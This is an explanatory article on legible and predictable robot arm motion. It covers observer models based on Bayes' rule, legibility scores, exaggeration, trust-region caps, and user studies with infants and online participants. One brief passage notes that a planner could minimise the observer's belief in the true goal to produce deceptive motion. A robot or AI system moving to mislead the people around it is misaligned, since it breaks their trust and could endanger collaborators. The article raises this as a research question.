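# Legible and Predictable Robot Motion: How Robots Shape What People Infer from Their Movement

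## What people infer from a moving robot

Legible and predictable motion are two kinds of movement that roboticists plan for robots that work near people. Both depend on an observer, a person who watches the robot and infers its intent, whether standing still or acting alongside it. Suppose a robot arm and a person are clearing a table, and the arm starts reaching towards two bottles that stand close together. The person wants to pick up whichever bottle the arm leaves, so they have to wait to see which one it will take. If the robot's hand moves in a straight line to the right-hand bottle, it heads roughly towards both bottles for much of the way, and the person finds out late. If the hand swings out to the right at the start, it travels farther and looks slightly odd, but the person can tell early which bottle it will take.

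Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, called the straight reach predictable and the curved one legible. Their main claim was that these properties differ in kind and often conflict, whereas earlier work had often described legibility as a result of expected motion.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

The names rest on a distinction from psychology. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely (2007) describe two inferences that people make when they watch someone act. A person who sees a friend busy in the kitchen and takes the activity for coffee making will predict a cup of coffee, which is an "action-to-goal" inference. A person who already knows that the friend wants coffee will expect the friend to get water from the tap, heat it and put coffee into a container, which is a "goal-to-action" inference. People switch between the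 two constantly. If the friend reaches for the box of tea bags, the observer infers that the goal is tea and predicts the next steps from there.

Neither inference has a unique answer. Someone who pours water from a bottle into a cup may be filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup or measuring the water. Someone who wants coffee could, in principle, start by planting a coffee bush. Csibra and Gergely call both inferences inverse problems because the available information allows too many solutions, and people can settle on one only by making further assumptions. Vision also depends on assumptions. Many arrangements of objects could produce the same flat image in the eye, and people judge whether a shaded surface bulges or dips partly by assuming that light comes from above.

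Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, carried the two inferences over to robots. The action becomes the path of the arm, and the goal becomes the place where the path ends. The definitions are then short:

- Functional motion reaches the goal and avoids collisions, and its planner considers nothing else.
- Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.
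- Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

Dragan (2015) points out in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that most robot motion is functional. That is enough for an industrial arm or a vacuum cleaner working alone. Many planners search for a path by random sampling and may return a different one on every run, which is not a problem when nobody is nearby. Planners that minimise a cost function vary less, since a small change in the task changes the path only slightly. Dragan calls such motion consistent, but distinguishes it from predictable motion because the planner still does not account for observers.

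Dragan and Srinivasa compare legible and predictable motion to two kinds of handwriting. A person writing for other readers takes some trouble to make the letters clear, but the same person writing a diary falls back on habit and spends as little effort as possible. The careful script is legible, and the everyday scrawl is predictable because it is what friends would expect to find if they opened the diary.

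People understandably treated predictable and legible motion as the same thing. If only one bottle is on the table, a hand that moves as expected also reveals its goal at once, because no other goal explains the movement. But when a second bottle would explain the movement equally well, a straight reach is predictable without being legible. Someone who knows the goal expects that movement, while anyone else has to guess which bottle the hand is reaching for.

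### Why people expect the efficient route

Csibra and Gergely argue that observers narrow down both inferences by also assuming that agents act efficiently, which they call the principle of rational action. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) gives an earlier version of the principle, in which a goal explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable one available for reaching that goal, given the physical constraints. An observer can make sense of a detour around a wall, but begins to look for another goal if the agent takes the same detour across an open floor.

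Much of the evidence comes from infants, who cannot describe what they expect. Researchers show them one event until their attention drops, change something, and time how long the infants look at what follows. They take a longer look as a sign that the event was unexpected. In the study that Csibra and Gergely describe, a small circle on a screen repeatedly approached a large circle by jumping over a rectangle. The researchers then removed the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle repeated its familiar jump than when it took a new, straight path. A review by Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) reports the same pattern across several such detour experiments with infants aged 6 to 12 months.

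Simpler explanations also fit these results. Infants might know only that things travel straight when nothing is in the way. They might start with no expectations and learn during the session that this particular circle moves efficiently, or notice only that it jumps higher when the barrier is higher.

Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, designed three experiments to separate these possibilities. In the first, 20 infants watched a red ball with a face leap over barriers of varying height, jumping just high enough to clear each one. Then a much lower barrier appeared. The ball made either a low jump, which was new to the infants, or a high jump, which they had already seen but which was now higher than necessary. Both paths were curved, so the infants could not distinguish them by expecting straight paths. They looked at the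 unnecessarily high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.4 seconds.

In a second experiment, Liu and Spelke placed the barriers beyond the goal, where they obstructed nothing, to check whether high, fast jumps were simply more fun to watch. In the third, the ball first jumped for no reason and only later met a real barrier, and the infants still expected it to take the path over it that took the least effort. This is hard to explain if they were extrapolating from the ball's earlier jumps.

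The samples are small and the measure is indirect, but the main result has been replicated at least once. Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, repeated the first experiment over video calls with 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months, who looked at the inefficient jump for 19.7 seconds and the efficient one for 14.1. Older infants seem to expect efficiency in the choice of a goal too. When two identical outcomes required different amounts of effort from an agent, 14- to 16-month-olds in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached* looked more towards the one that required less.

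People may extend this expectation to machines. Csibra and Gergely compare three ways in which a person might work out an actor's goal. Recalling what similar actions have led to before doesn't help with an unfamiliar movement, and imagining oneself in the actor's place assumes a body like one's own. Reasoning from efficiency requires only a guess about what the actor can do and what stands in its way, and the observer need not credit the actor with a mind. Csibra and Gergely cite studies in which infants applied this reasoning to puppets, robots and plain geometric shapes, some of which showed no sign of being alive.

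Cues borrowed from human behaviour, such as gaze, carry over to robots less reliably. According to the scoping review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, infants from six and a half months could identify the goals of a humanoid robot, but 12-month-olds did not expect an object to appear where a robot was looking, although they do when a person is looking. It may therefore be better to focus on designing a robot's path than its eyes, though findings from infants in a laboratory may not apply to adults clearing a table.

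An observer who does not know an actor's constraints will misjudge which movements are efficient. This weakness in the principle matters more for robots than for people, because most observers know roughly how a human elbow bends, but few know which reaches are easy for a robot arm with seven joints.

### Cost, probability and updating

To plan with these inferences, a robot must be able to compute them. Dragan and Srinivasa start with a cost function, C, which assigns every possible path a number representing the effort that the observer supposedly expects the robot to keep low. The simplest choice for C is path length. Because C describes the observer's expectation, it need not match the robot's actual effort. A path that saves electricity still has a high C if people find it roundabout.

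The most predictable path is then the one with the lowest cost. Not every small deviation surprises observers, so the model gives every other path some probability, which falls as the path's cost rises.

In the other inference, a person works out the goal from the path. The robot's observer model estimates how a person turns the motion seen so far into probabilities over goals. It starts with a probability for each goal, which is 50 per cent for each of the two bottles if there is no reason to favour one. Suppose the hand's first few centimetres of movement are three times as likely if the arm is reaching for the right-hand bottle as for the left. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, then raises the probability of the right-hand bottle to 75 per cent. Further movement that favours it by the same ratio raises the probability to 90 per cent.

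Those ratios come from the cost function. For each bottle, the model adds the cost of the movement so far to the lowest possible cost of finishing at that bottle, then compares the total with the lowest possible cost of reaching it from the start. The excess measures how wasteful the movement would be if that bottle were the goal, and the probabilities depend on how much the excess differs between bottles. A straight reach between two close bottles wastes almost no effort whichever is the goal, so the probabilities hardly move. A swing to the right wastes a little effort if the goal is on the right and much more if it is on the left, so the bottle on the right becomes more probable.

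So the most probable path to a goal is generally not the path that makes that goal most probable. Dragan traces this to a difference between inferring intent and conveying it. An observer infers intent by comparing goals and picking one. To convey its intent, a robot has to search through paths while accounting for every goal the observer might be considering. The most efficient path to the bottle on the right can do poorly in that search because it also suits the bottle on the left.

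Recent work on generating robot motion with diffusion models, a kind of generative AI, also distinguishes predictability from legibility. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes predictability as maximising P(ξ | g), the probability of the path ξ given the goal g, and legibility as maximising P(g | ξ), the probability of the goal given the path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) also gives more weight to the early part of the path, because a cue that arrives at the end is of little use to someone who is waiting.

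### Legible motion before 2013

Roboticists had used the word "legible" for years without defining it mathematically. Dragan and Srinivasa, who survey this earlier work, note that papers usually explained the word by saying that people should be able to recognise, infer or understand what the robot intends. The methods, however, mostly pursued related goals. Beetz and colleagues in 2010 tried to make motion more expected, for instance by having the robot learn from demonstrations. Others, among them Alami and colleagues in 2006 and Mainprice and colleagues in 2010, made the robot easier to see. Neither approach settles the case of the two bottles, because a person can clearly see the robot make an ordinary reach and still not know where it will end.

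Other researchers borrowed techniques from film animators, who have long experience making drawn figures understandable. These include anticipation, a small preparatory movement that warns the audience of an action, and exaggeration, which pushes a movement beyond its natural extent.

Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), in *Expressing Thought*, tested anticipation on an animated version of the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. They did so because a robot often stands still while it computes a path and then starts abruptly. Even robotics researchers had mistaken a robot in this state for an idle one and narrowly escaped its moving arm. Dooley, an animator at Pixar, produced clips in which the robot opened a door, delivered a drink, ushered a person into a room or asked for help plugging itself in. In some clips, the robot first showed forethought, such as looking around the door handle and scratching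 its head.

The 273 respondents perceived the robot differently when it showed forethought. But forethought made no significant difference to whether their descriptions of its intention contained the right keyword, such as "open" or "enter" for the door. The keyword count was a crude measure. It recorded whether people identified the task correctly but not how soon, and legibility is now defined by both.

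Gielniak and Thomaz (2012), in *Enhancing Interaction Through Exaggerated Motion Synthesis*, found no earlier attempt to bring exaggeration to robots and wrote an algorithm that produced it automatically. The algorithm amplified the joint movements that contributed most to a gesture and damped the rest. Their humanoid robot, Simon, acted out a fable with 13 gestures. People who saw only exaggerated gestures rated the robot 5.2 out of 7 for being engaging, against 3.5 among those who saw none, and exaggeration also helped people remember details of the story. The exaggeration served as emphasis, since no objects were present and nobody had to guess where a hand was going. In legible motion, exaggeration has the narrower meaning of a departure from the expected path that makes one goal look more likely than the others.

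*Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, concluded that animation techniques generally help people understand what a robot intends to do. But the techniques lacked a rule for unfamiliar scenes, such as how far and in which direction to swing the hand when the bottles have moved. Dragan and her colleagues supplied one by having the planner maximise the probability that an observer assigns to the correct goal.

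That calculation does not require the belief to be true. Dragan notes that a planner can also minimise the probability of the correct goal, which yields deceptive motion. Even the helpful swing to the right is a movement the arm would not make if nobody were watching. If a robot chooses its motion for the belief it produces, when does that inform people, and when does it mislead them?

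## An arm reaching for one of two objects

A planner choosing between a straight reach and a swing to the right needs one number for how well a path matches what people expect and another for how early it reveals the goal. Dragan and colleagues proposed both in 2013, and Dragan and Srinivasa gave the full derivation the following year. Both numbers depend on the cost function, C, so they will be inaccurate if people expect the robot to save effort in some way that C leaves out. This seems to have happened with one of the three characters in the researchers' main experiment.

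### From effort to probability

Let S be the point where the hand starts, Q the point it has reached, and G an object it might be reaching for. Roboticists usually write a path as ξ, the Greek letter xi, so ξSQ is the movement from S to Q that the observer has already seen. The observer model applies Bayes' rule to every goal in the scene:

P(G | ξSQ) ∝ P(ξSQ | G) × P(G)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The model computes the right-hand side for each goal and divides by the total, so the probabilities add up to one. P(G) is the prior, the probability of a goal before the hand moves. Dragan and Srinivasa give every goal the same prior, though they note that people's ideas about what the robot can do could change it.

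The harder term is P(ξSQ | G), the probability of seeing this movement if G is the goal. The hand could travel from S to G along many paths, each with its own probability. P(ξSQ | G) is the share of the total probability that belongs to paths beginning with the movement the observer has just seen.

To give each path a probability, Dragan assumes only that the observer has some idea of how costly the robot's paths are on average. Many probability distributions fit any given average. The principle of maximum entropy picks the one that spreads the probability as evenly as the average allows, and so adds no further assumptions. It has a simple form:

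P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C(ξ))

Each additional unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7. The derivation also produces a multiplier for C that sets how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Dragan folds this multiplier into C, but its value affects the numbers in the example below.

Cost adds up along a path, so the probability of a whole path is a product of terms for its parts. That allows the model to split off the movement already seen:

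P(ξSQ | G) = exp(−C(ξSQ)) × [sum of exp(−C) over all paths from Q to G] ÷ [sum of exp(−C) over all paths from S to G]

These sums run over infinitely many paths. A computer can evaluate them exactly for a dot moving on a plane, but an arm with many joints requires too much computation. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sums with Laplace's method, which relies on the lowest-cost path contributing the most. A tiny change to that path in any direction leaves the cost almost unchanged, because otherwise some change would lower it. Larger changes raise the cost like the sides of a bowl. The contributions of the surrounding paths then form a bell curve, and there is a formula for the area under one. Each sum reduces to exp(−V), where V is the cost of the lowest-cost path, times a factor for the steepness of the bowl. If C is quadratic, that factor is the same for every goal and cancels out.

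Writing V(Q→G) for the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, the result is:

P(G | ξSQ) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(ξSQ) − V(Q→G)) ÷ exp(−V(S→G))

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the exponentials measure how wasteful the observed movement would be if G were the goal. The cost of the movement so far, C(ξSQ), is the same whichever goal the observer has in mind. It cancels, which leaves:

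P(G | ξSQ) ∝ P(G) × exp(V(S→G) − V(Q→G))

The exponent is the progress the hand has made towards G, measured in cost, so the goal with the most progress gains the most. The shorter formula also shows a weakness in the model, which ignores how the hand reached its current position. A person who watched the hand loop twice around the table before arriving at Q would probably wonder whether the robot was broken, but the model gives the same probabilities as if the hand had come straight.

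### A worked example

The numbers here are made up for illustration. Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for a bottle at (1, 4), while another bottle stands at (−1, 4). The two goals have equal priors, and the cost is path length. One path runs straight to (1, 4). The other runs straight to (1.5, 2) and then straight to (1, 4).

| Position of the hand | Distance left to the true goal | Distance left to the other goal | Probability of the true goal |
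|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 4.12 | 4.12 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 2), halfway along the straight path | 2.06 | 2.50 | 0.61 |
| (1.5, 2), the corner of the bent path | 2.06 | 3.20 | 0.76 |
| (1, 4), the true goal | 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |

On the straight path, the hand at (0.5, 2) has come 2.06 units closer to the true goal and 1.62 units closer to the other one. The difference is 0.44, and exp(0.44) is about 1.55, so the odds in favour of the true goal are 1.55 to 1 and its probability is 0.61. At (1.5, 2), the hand has made the same progress towards the true goal but has come only 0.92 units closer to the other. The difference is now 1.14, the odds are about 3.1 to 1, and the probability is 0.76. All of the improvement comes from staying away from the wrong bottle. The detour through (1.5, 2) makes the whole path 4.56 units long instead of 4.12, about 11 per cent longer.

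In the last row, the hand has reached the bottle, but the model still gives a 12 per cent chance that the other bottle is the goal. With path length as the cost, the hidden multiplier and the distance between the bottles limit the odds, and here that distance is only 2 units. Doubling every distance in the scene would raise the probabilities at the two waypoints from 0.61 and 0.76 to 0.71 and 0.91. Measuring the same table in units half the size, or assuming an observer who is stricter about efficiency, would have the same effect. The probabilities are therefore more useful for comparing paths than as literal estimates of anyone's confidence.

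Path length is also not quadratic, so the steepness factors do not cancel exactly and the formula is a rougher approximation than it would otherwise be. In most of their own examples, Dragan and Srinivasa use a quadratic cost, half the squared speed added up over the whole movement:

C(ξ) = ½ ∫ |ξ′(t)|² dt

A straight line at constant speed minimizes this cost function, so for a hand moving over an empty table, both cost functions give the same expected path.

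### Scoring a whole path

The predictability score follows directly from the probability of a path:

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

The predictability score lies between 0 and 1, and the path with the lowest cost scores highest. In the illustration, the bent path has a cost 0.44 higher than the straight one, so its score is about 65 per cent as high.

Legibility needs an extra step because the probability of the true goal changes as the hand moves. The score averages that probability over the whole movement, with a weight f(t) for each moment:

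Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The weight is then greatest at the start and falls steadily to zero on arrival. If the hand moves at constant speed in the illustration, the straight path scores about 0.58 and the bent path about 0.64. The two scores thus rank the two paths in opposite orders.

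### How exaggeration emerges

*Generating Legible Motion*, by Dragan and Srinivasa, uses gradient ascent to find a path with a high legibility score. The planner starts from the most predictable path, stored as a series of waypoints. For each waypoint, it calculates which direction of movement would raise the score fastest. It moves the waypoints a little in those directions, recalculates and repeats, often hundreds of times. If each waypoint moved independently, the path would become jagged, so the planner spreads every shift along the rest of the path. Dragan compares the result to an elastic band, which bends as a whole when someone pulls it at one point.

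Moving a waypoint changes the cost of finishing at each goal, and the score rises when the cost for the wrong goal increases relative to the cost for the correct one. With two goals and the squared-speed cost, the score rises fastest when the waypoint moves in the direction from the wrong goal to the correct one, wherever the waypoint is. In the illustration, that is directly to the right. Since the start and end of the path are fixed, the middle bows outwards, and the hand swings away from the other bottle before coming back to its target.

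The swing appears because it raises the planner's score. Animators would recognise it as exaggeration, but Dragan and Srinivasa gave the planner no rule about exaggerating and no example to copy.

The results change with the scene in ways that mostly make sense:

- Bottles that stand closer together lead to a larger swing, because the straight path distinguishes between them less well.
- So do bottles that are closer to the hand. Over a short distance, changing course for the other bottle would cost little, so the movement so far is weaker evidence.
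- A different weight f(t) moves the bulge earlier or later along the path.
- If the true goal stands between two others, the most legible path is the straight one, since a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour.

People presumably expect a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, and Dragan and Srinivasa tried a cost function that also penalises coming close to one. The legible path still went nearer to the obstacle than the predictable one did, because this made it clearer which of the two goals the arm was reaching for. Legible motion is therefore different from keeping away from objects, even though the two can look alike when the only thing to avoid is the other bottle.

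Gradient ascent does not guarantee the best path, because it climbs to the nearest peak in the score, which can depend on the starting path. In the simple scene with two goals, the score has no peak and keeps rising, ever more slowly, as the path goes farther out. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore added a trust region, a cap on the path's cost.

The method can also shape the motion of a whole arm. For an arm with seven joints reaching for one of two objects, the optimisation ran in real time and moved the hand much as in the two-dimensional examples. Dragan and Srinivasa are cautious about this result, both because of what they had seen in their experiment and because they did not know what people expect when so many joints move at once.

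### Testing the scores on people

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They watched videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a human actor or HERB, a mobile robot with two arms. For each character, the researchers designed two paths, one with the higher predictability score and the other with the higher legibility score. They designed these paths by hand, so the experiment tested the scores but not the planner.

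The researchers tried to vary only the path of the hand. HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements were identical in both videos, and its wrist turned as a human wrist naturally does. The researchers cropped out the actor's head so that viewers couldn't follow the actor's gaze, and they slowed the videos down so that differences in people's reaction times would matter less. For HERB, the predictability scores were 0.54 for the straighter path and 0.42 for the other, while the legibility scores were 0.63 and 0.67. The legibility scores are close, so even a perfect observer model would not have predicted a dramatic difference in how people responded.

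Different people took part in the two halves of the experiment. Those in the predictability half saw the character at rest, learned which object it would reach for, imagined the movement and drew it. The drawing ensured they formed an expectation before seeing anything move. They then watched both paths in turn and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched what they had imagined.

In the legibility half, each person watched one video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew which object the character was reaching for. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came. Each person saw only one video because the goal was always the object on the right, so having seen one would have given them an unfair advantage on the next.

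On average, people rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher than the legible ones for matching their expectation. In the other half, the legible paths had a mean score of 6.75 and the predictable paths 5.73. Guessing at random moments would have scored about 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant and in the direction the model predicted, but they were small. The effect size was .02 in each case, so the choice of path accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's responses. The rest came from other sources, including differences between people.

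The researchers point out a flaw in the scoring rule. A zero for a wrong guess treats the person as if they would have stayed wrong to the end, even though everyone can see the goal once the hand arrives. So they also estimated how likely people were to be right at each moment, starting from an even chance and ending in certainty. By that measure, the legible path scored higher throughout. The advantage was clear for the dot and for HERB but weaker for the human actor. People who watched the actor's exaggerated reach usually guessed correctly, but they waited longer before guessing. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate.

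One p-value in the results, 0.28, is probably a misprint for 0.028. When the researchers compared the predictability ratings for each character separately, the difference was highly significant for the dot. For the human actor, they report an adjusted p-value of 0.28 and still count the result as support for their hypothesis, although a p-value that high means the difference would turn up fairly often by chance. Dragan repeats the figure of 0.28. Dragan and Srinivasa seem to have left out a zero elsewhere too, since *Generating Legible Motion* gives a p-value of 0.45, far too large for a test statistic of 2.43. If 0.28 were correct, the straight path would have been reliably more predictable only for the dot.

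Even so, the hypothesis was only that two paths can exist for the same task, one more predictable and the other more legible, and the dot is enough to support it. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens outside scenes that the researchers chose for their ambiguity, or whether legible motion helps people work with a robot. The participants watched slowed-down videos and had no bottle of their own to pick up, so they gained nothing by guessing the goal a little sooner. A later study measured how legible motion affects shared work by having people fill tea orders alongside a robot.

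### HERB's unexpected straight reach

The prediction about expectations failed for HERB. In people's ratings, the legible path matched what they had imagined at least as well as the supposedly predictable path did. Their drawings help explain why. People mostly drew straight lines for the dot and the human actor, but for HERB, some drew straight lines and others drew curves that resembled the legible path.

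To find out what people had been thinking, the researchers asked five others, none with a technical background, to describe how HERB would reach for the object. Each imagined a different motion, for a different reason. The first thought the robot's hand was so big it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. The second also expected it to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a person. The third thought HERB was too stiff to reach as people do and would move one joint at a time, so its hand would trace two straight lines with a corner between them. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

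All of these are sensible guesses about an unfamiliar machine. The five people disagreed about which path was efficient because they disagreed about what HERB could do and what it would have to avoid. No single cost function can match all their expectations. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the person watching it, which is why they later tried both learning people's expectations and changing them.

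The failure also makes the legibility result for HERB harder to interpret. In the model, the curved path is legible because it departs from the expected one. But if many people already expected HERB to come in from the right, the curve may have revealed the goal because it was the normal way for this robot to reach for that object. The result therefore supports the claim that the curved path is easier to read, but not the claim that the robot had to move less predictably to achieve this.

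A second follow-up weakly suggests that a single example can change how people expect HERB to move. Dragan first showed 16 people online a video of HERB making a predictable reach towards an object in a different place. They then watched the original two paths, and 70 per cent chose the straighter one as closer to what they expected. Dragan reports that this is significantly above chance, with a p-value of .0251, but that does not fit a group of 16. If 11 of the 16 had chosen one of two options, the p-value would be about 0.11, so either one of the numbers is wrong or people judged more than one pair of videos.

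### The legibility score on other paths

Dragan and Srinivasa tested one pair of paths for each character, designed with their own scores in mind. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) point out in *A new approach to evaluating legibility* that most researchers in the field similarly compare the path their own method rates best with one alternative, which reveals little about whether the method ranks other paths correctly. Wallkotter and colleagues instead designed a set of paths without using any of the methods, measured how well people could read them, and checked whether the methods' scores agreed with those measurements. They tested ten scoring formulas from six papers, including the one by Dragan and Srinivasa.

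In the first test, a robot arm reached for one of three coloured objects along eight different paths. Each of 640 people watched four clips of a single path, showing 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the movement, and guessed the target after each clip. The formulas agreed moderately with the share of correct guesses, with rank correlations of around 0.5 in size, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score by Dragan and Srinivasa did about as well as most of the others. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because people guess better when they have seen more of a path, and most sensible scores also rise as the hand gets closer to its target.

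The second test was less favourable to Dragan and Srinivasa's score. A simulated arm moved towards one of four cubes along two paths, and 102 people saw the first half of each movement from one of three camera angles. The straighter path scored as more legible, but people guessed the target more accurately from the other, so the correlation was negative. With only two paths, a single wrong ranking is enough to make the correlation negative, so this is weak evidence against the score.

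The same movement was easier or harder to read depending on where the viewer stood, but the original score doesn't account for the viewer's position. It measures distances in the room, while people see a flat view in which a swing towards or away from them can almost disappear. Nikolaidis and colleagues later developed a version that first projects the path onto the flat image the viewer sees, and it matched people's guesses better than the original.

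These results matter for newer research because running a formula takes much less effort than running an experiment with people. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* says that the reach for one of two blocks has become a standard test, and describes a system that can produce anything from a deliberately ambiguous reach to a highly legible one. The evaluation was entirely in simulation and used two formulas for legibility, with no human participants. If such formulas agree only moderately with people, a higher score is a reason to expect that people will recognise the goal sooner, but confirming it still requires an experiment with people.

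## Where exaggeration stops helping

In the scene with two bottles, a swing to the right raised the probability of the right-hand bottle from 0.61 to 0.76. A wider swing would raise it further, and the legibility score puts no limit on the width. But at some point people will find the movement more puzzling than helpful. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore added a limit to the planner, then ran two studies to find where it should be.

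### A score with no peak

The hand again starts at (0, 0) and reaches for the bottle at (1, 4), while the other bottle stands at (−1, 4). Suppose it goes out to (5, 2) before turning back. With path length as the cost, the probability of the true goal at that waypoint is 0.86. The whole path is 9.86 units long, about 2.4 times as long as the straight one. The smaller detour through (1.5, 2) added 0.44 units to the straight path and raised the probability by 0.15. Going out to (5, 2) instead adds another 5.3 units and raises the probability by only another 0.10.

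With this cost function, moving the hand even to the far end of the room would not raise the probability much more. Because the bottles stand 2 units apart, the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) cannot exceed 2, which limits the probability to about 0.88.

That ceiling disappears if the lowest cost of finishing at a bottle is half the squared distance to it, which is what the squared-speed cost gives for a movement lasting one unit of time. For a hand at (x, y), the log-odds in favour of the true goal are then:

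½[(x + 1)² + (y − 4)²] − ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 4)²] = 2x

The height y cancels, so only the distance to the right matters, and each further unit multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

| Waypoint | Length of the whole path, relative to the straight one | Probability with path length as cost | Probability with half the squared distance as cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| (1.5, 2) | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
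| (5, 2) | 2.4 | 0.86 | 0.99995 |

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with two goals and the squared-speed cost, the outward push on each waypoint reaches zero only at infinity, where the path's cost is also infinite. Moving the waypoints farther out therefore keeps raising the legibility score, but the gains become tiny because the score cannot exceed 1. How far the hand swings out then depends on how long the programmer lets the planner run.

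### The explanation that the model leaves out

The observer model divides all the probability between the two bottles, so evidence against the left-hand bottle counts as evidence for the right-hand one, even when the hand is nowhere near either. But people can consider other explanations. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that someone who watches a very strange movement may decide that the robot is malfunctioning or pursuing neither goal. Dragan (2015) calls this the "something else" hypothesis.

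A made-up example shows how much difference it can make. Suppose the observer starts with a 2 per cent suspicion that the robot is doing something else, and that this suspicion explains any movement as well as a goal explains a perfectly efficient one. With path length as the cost, the probabilities become:

| Waypoint | True goal, two goals only | True goal, with "something else" added | "Something else" |
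|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| (5, 2) | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

The modest detour still helps almost as much as before. The extreme one leads the observer to conclude that the robot is not reaching for either bottle. At (5, 2), the right-hand bottle is still over six times as probable as the left-hand one, but both are now improbable.

The extra hypothesis also makes the model's inference depend on how the hand reached its current position. The cost of the movement so far counts against both bottles but not against "something else", so it no longer cancels out. If the hand loops twice around the table, the model now assigns a higher probability to "something else".

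### Capping the cost

Dragan and Srinivasa did not add this hypothesis to the planner. They used a trust region instead, which requires the cost of the whole path to stay at or below a number β:

C(ξ) ≤ β

Dragan explains why this is a reasonable substitute. A cap on the cost of a whole path also limits how wasteful any part of it can look, which in turn limits how probable "something else" can become. The planner then works as follows:

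1. It starts from the most predictable path and calculates the change that would raise the legibility score fastest, as before.
2. If the changed path costs less than β, the planner keeps it and repeats the first step.
3. Once the path reaches the cap, the planner estimates how the cost would respond to small changes, treating the relationship as a straight line. It removes the part of the proposed change that would alter the cost and keeps the rest.
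4. Because the straight-line estimate is slightly wrong, the planner adds a small correction to bring the cost back to β.

When the cost C reaches the cap β, the planner in effect follows the gradient of Legibility − λC, where λ is the weight on each unit of cost. Below the cap, λ is zero. The planner computes λ as it runs, so the programmer has to choose only β.

Choosing β is still a problem. Dragan notes that even a planner with an exact model of "something else" would need a similar number for the observer's initial suspicion. A cap of 40 in one scene also means little in another, because the cost depends on the units, the distances and the choice of C. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning β from the person watching or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is. The robot could measure this by calculating the legibility score of the most predictable path.

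The right limit on exaggeration may also depend on who or what is moving. People hesitated over the human actor's exaggerated reach, so Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a human character would need a smaller trust region than a dot or a robot.

### Testing seven caps

To test whether a best cap exists, Dragan and Srinivasa had the planner generate seven paths for a dot moving towards one of two goals. One was the most predictable path, labelled β = 0. The caps for the other six doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses after removing those that were incomplete or came from people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one path in a slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they felt confident about the goal. The scoring rule was the same as in the earlier experiment.

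The cap accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 2 per cent for the choice of path in the earlier experiment. Every path with a cap of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the predictable path, and the average score was highest with a cap of 40.

Dragan and Srinivasa had also expected the score to fall once the path became too strange, but it didn't fall significantly even at 320. A further test suggested that any drop between 40 and 320 was smaller than 2.81 points, though this result only just reached the usual threshold for significance.

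The times when people stopped the video help explain this. With very high caps, people either guessed near the beginning or waited until near the end. Those who guessed early relied on the first sweep to one side, which is a strong cue, and never had to interpret the rest of the movement. Those who waited saw the dot arrive. The scoring rule therefore revealed little about what people thought in the middle of the movement.

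The researchers then ran a follow-up with 90 people, who saw the first half of a path with a cap of 0, 40 or 320. Each person guessed the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7 and said how strongly they believed the robot was heading for neither goal. A confident wrong guess counted against a path.

Confidence was higher at 40 than at 320 or on the predictable path. The p-value of 0.45 for the comparison between 40 and 320 is apparently a misprint, as the test statistic corresponds to about 0.02 before any correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between 40 and 320 was larger in the "neither goal" ratings, which were much lower at 40 (t(57) = 5.7, p < 0.001).

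These answers fit the "something else" hypothesis well. They are also the only direct evidence that too much exaggeration does harm, since the main experiment found a plateau. The researchers designed the follow-up after seeing that plateau, and it covers three paths of a single dot. It supports the claim that extreme exaggeration makes people doubt what they are seeing, but the doubt could begin anywhere between 40 and 320.

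The plateau may be reason enough for a robot to stop at 40, because beyond that the path gets longer but no clearer. Dragan and Srinivasa also acknowledge that the trust region only keeps the planner away from paths where the observer model fails, without repairing the model.

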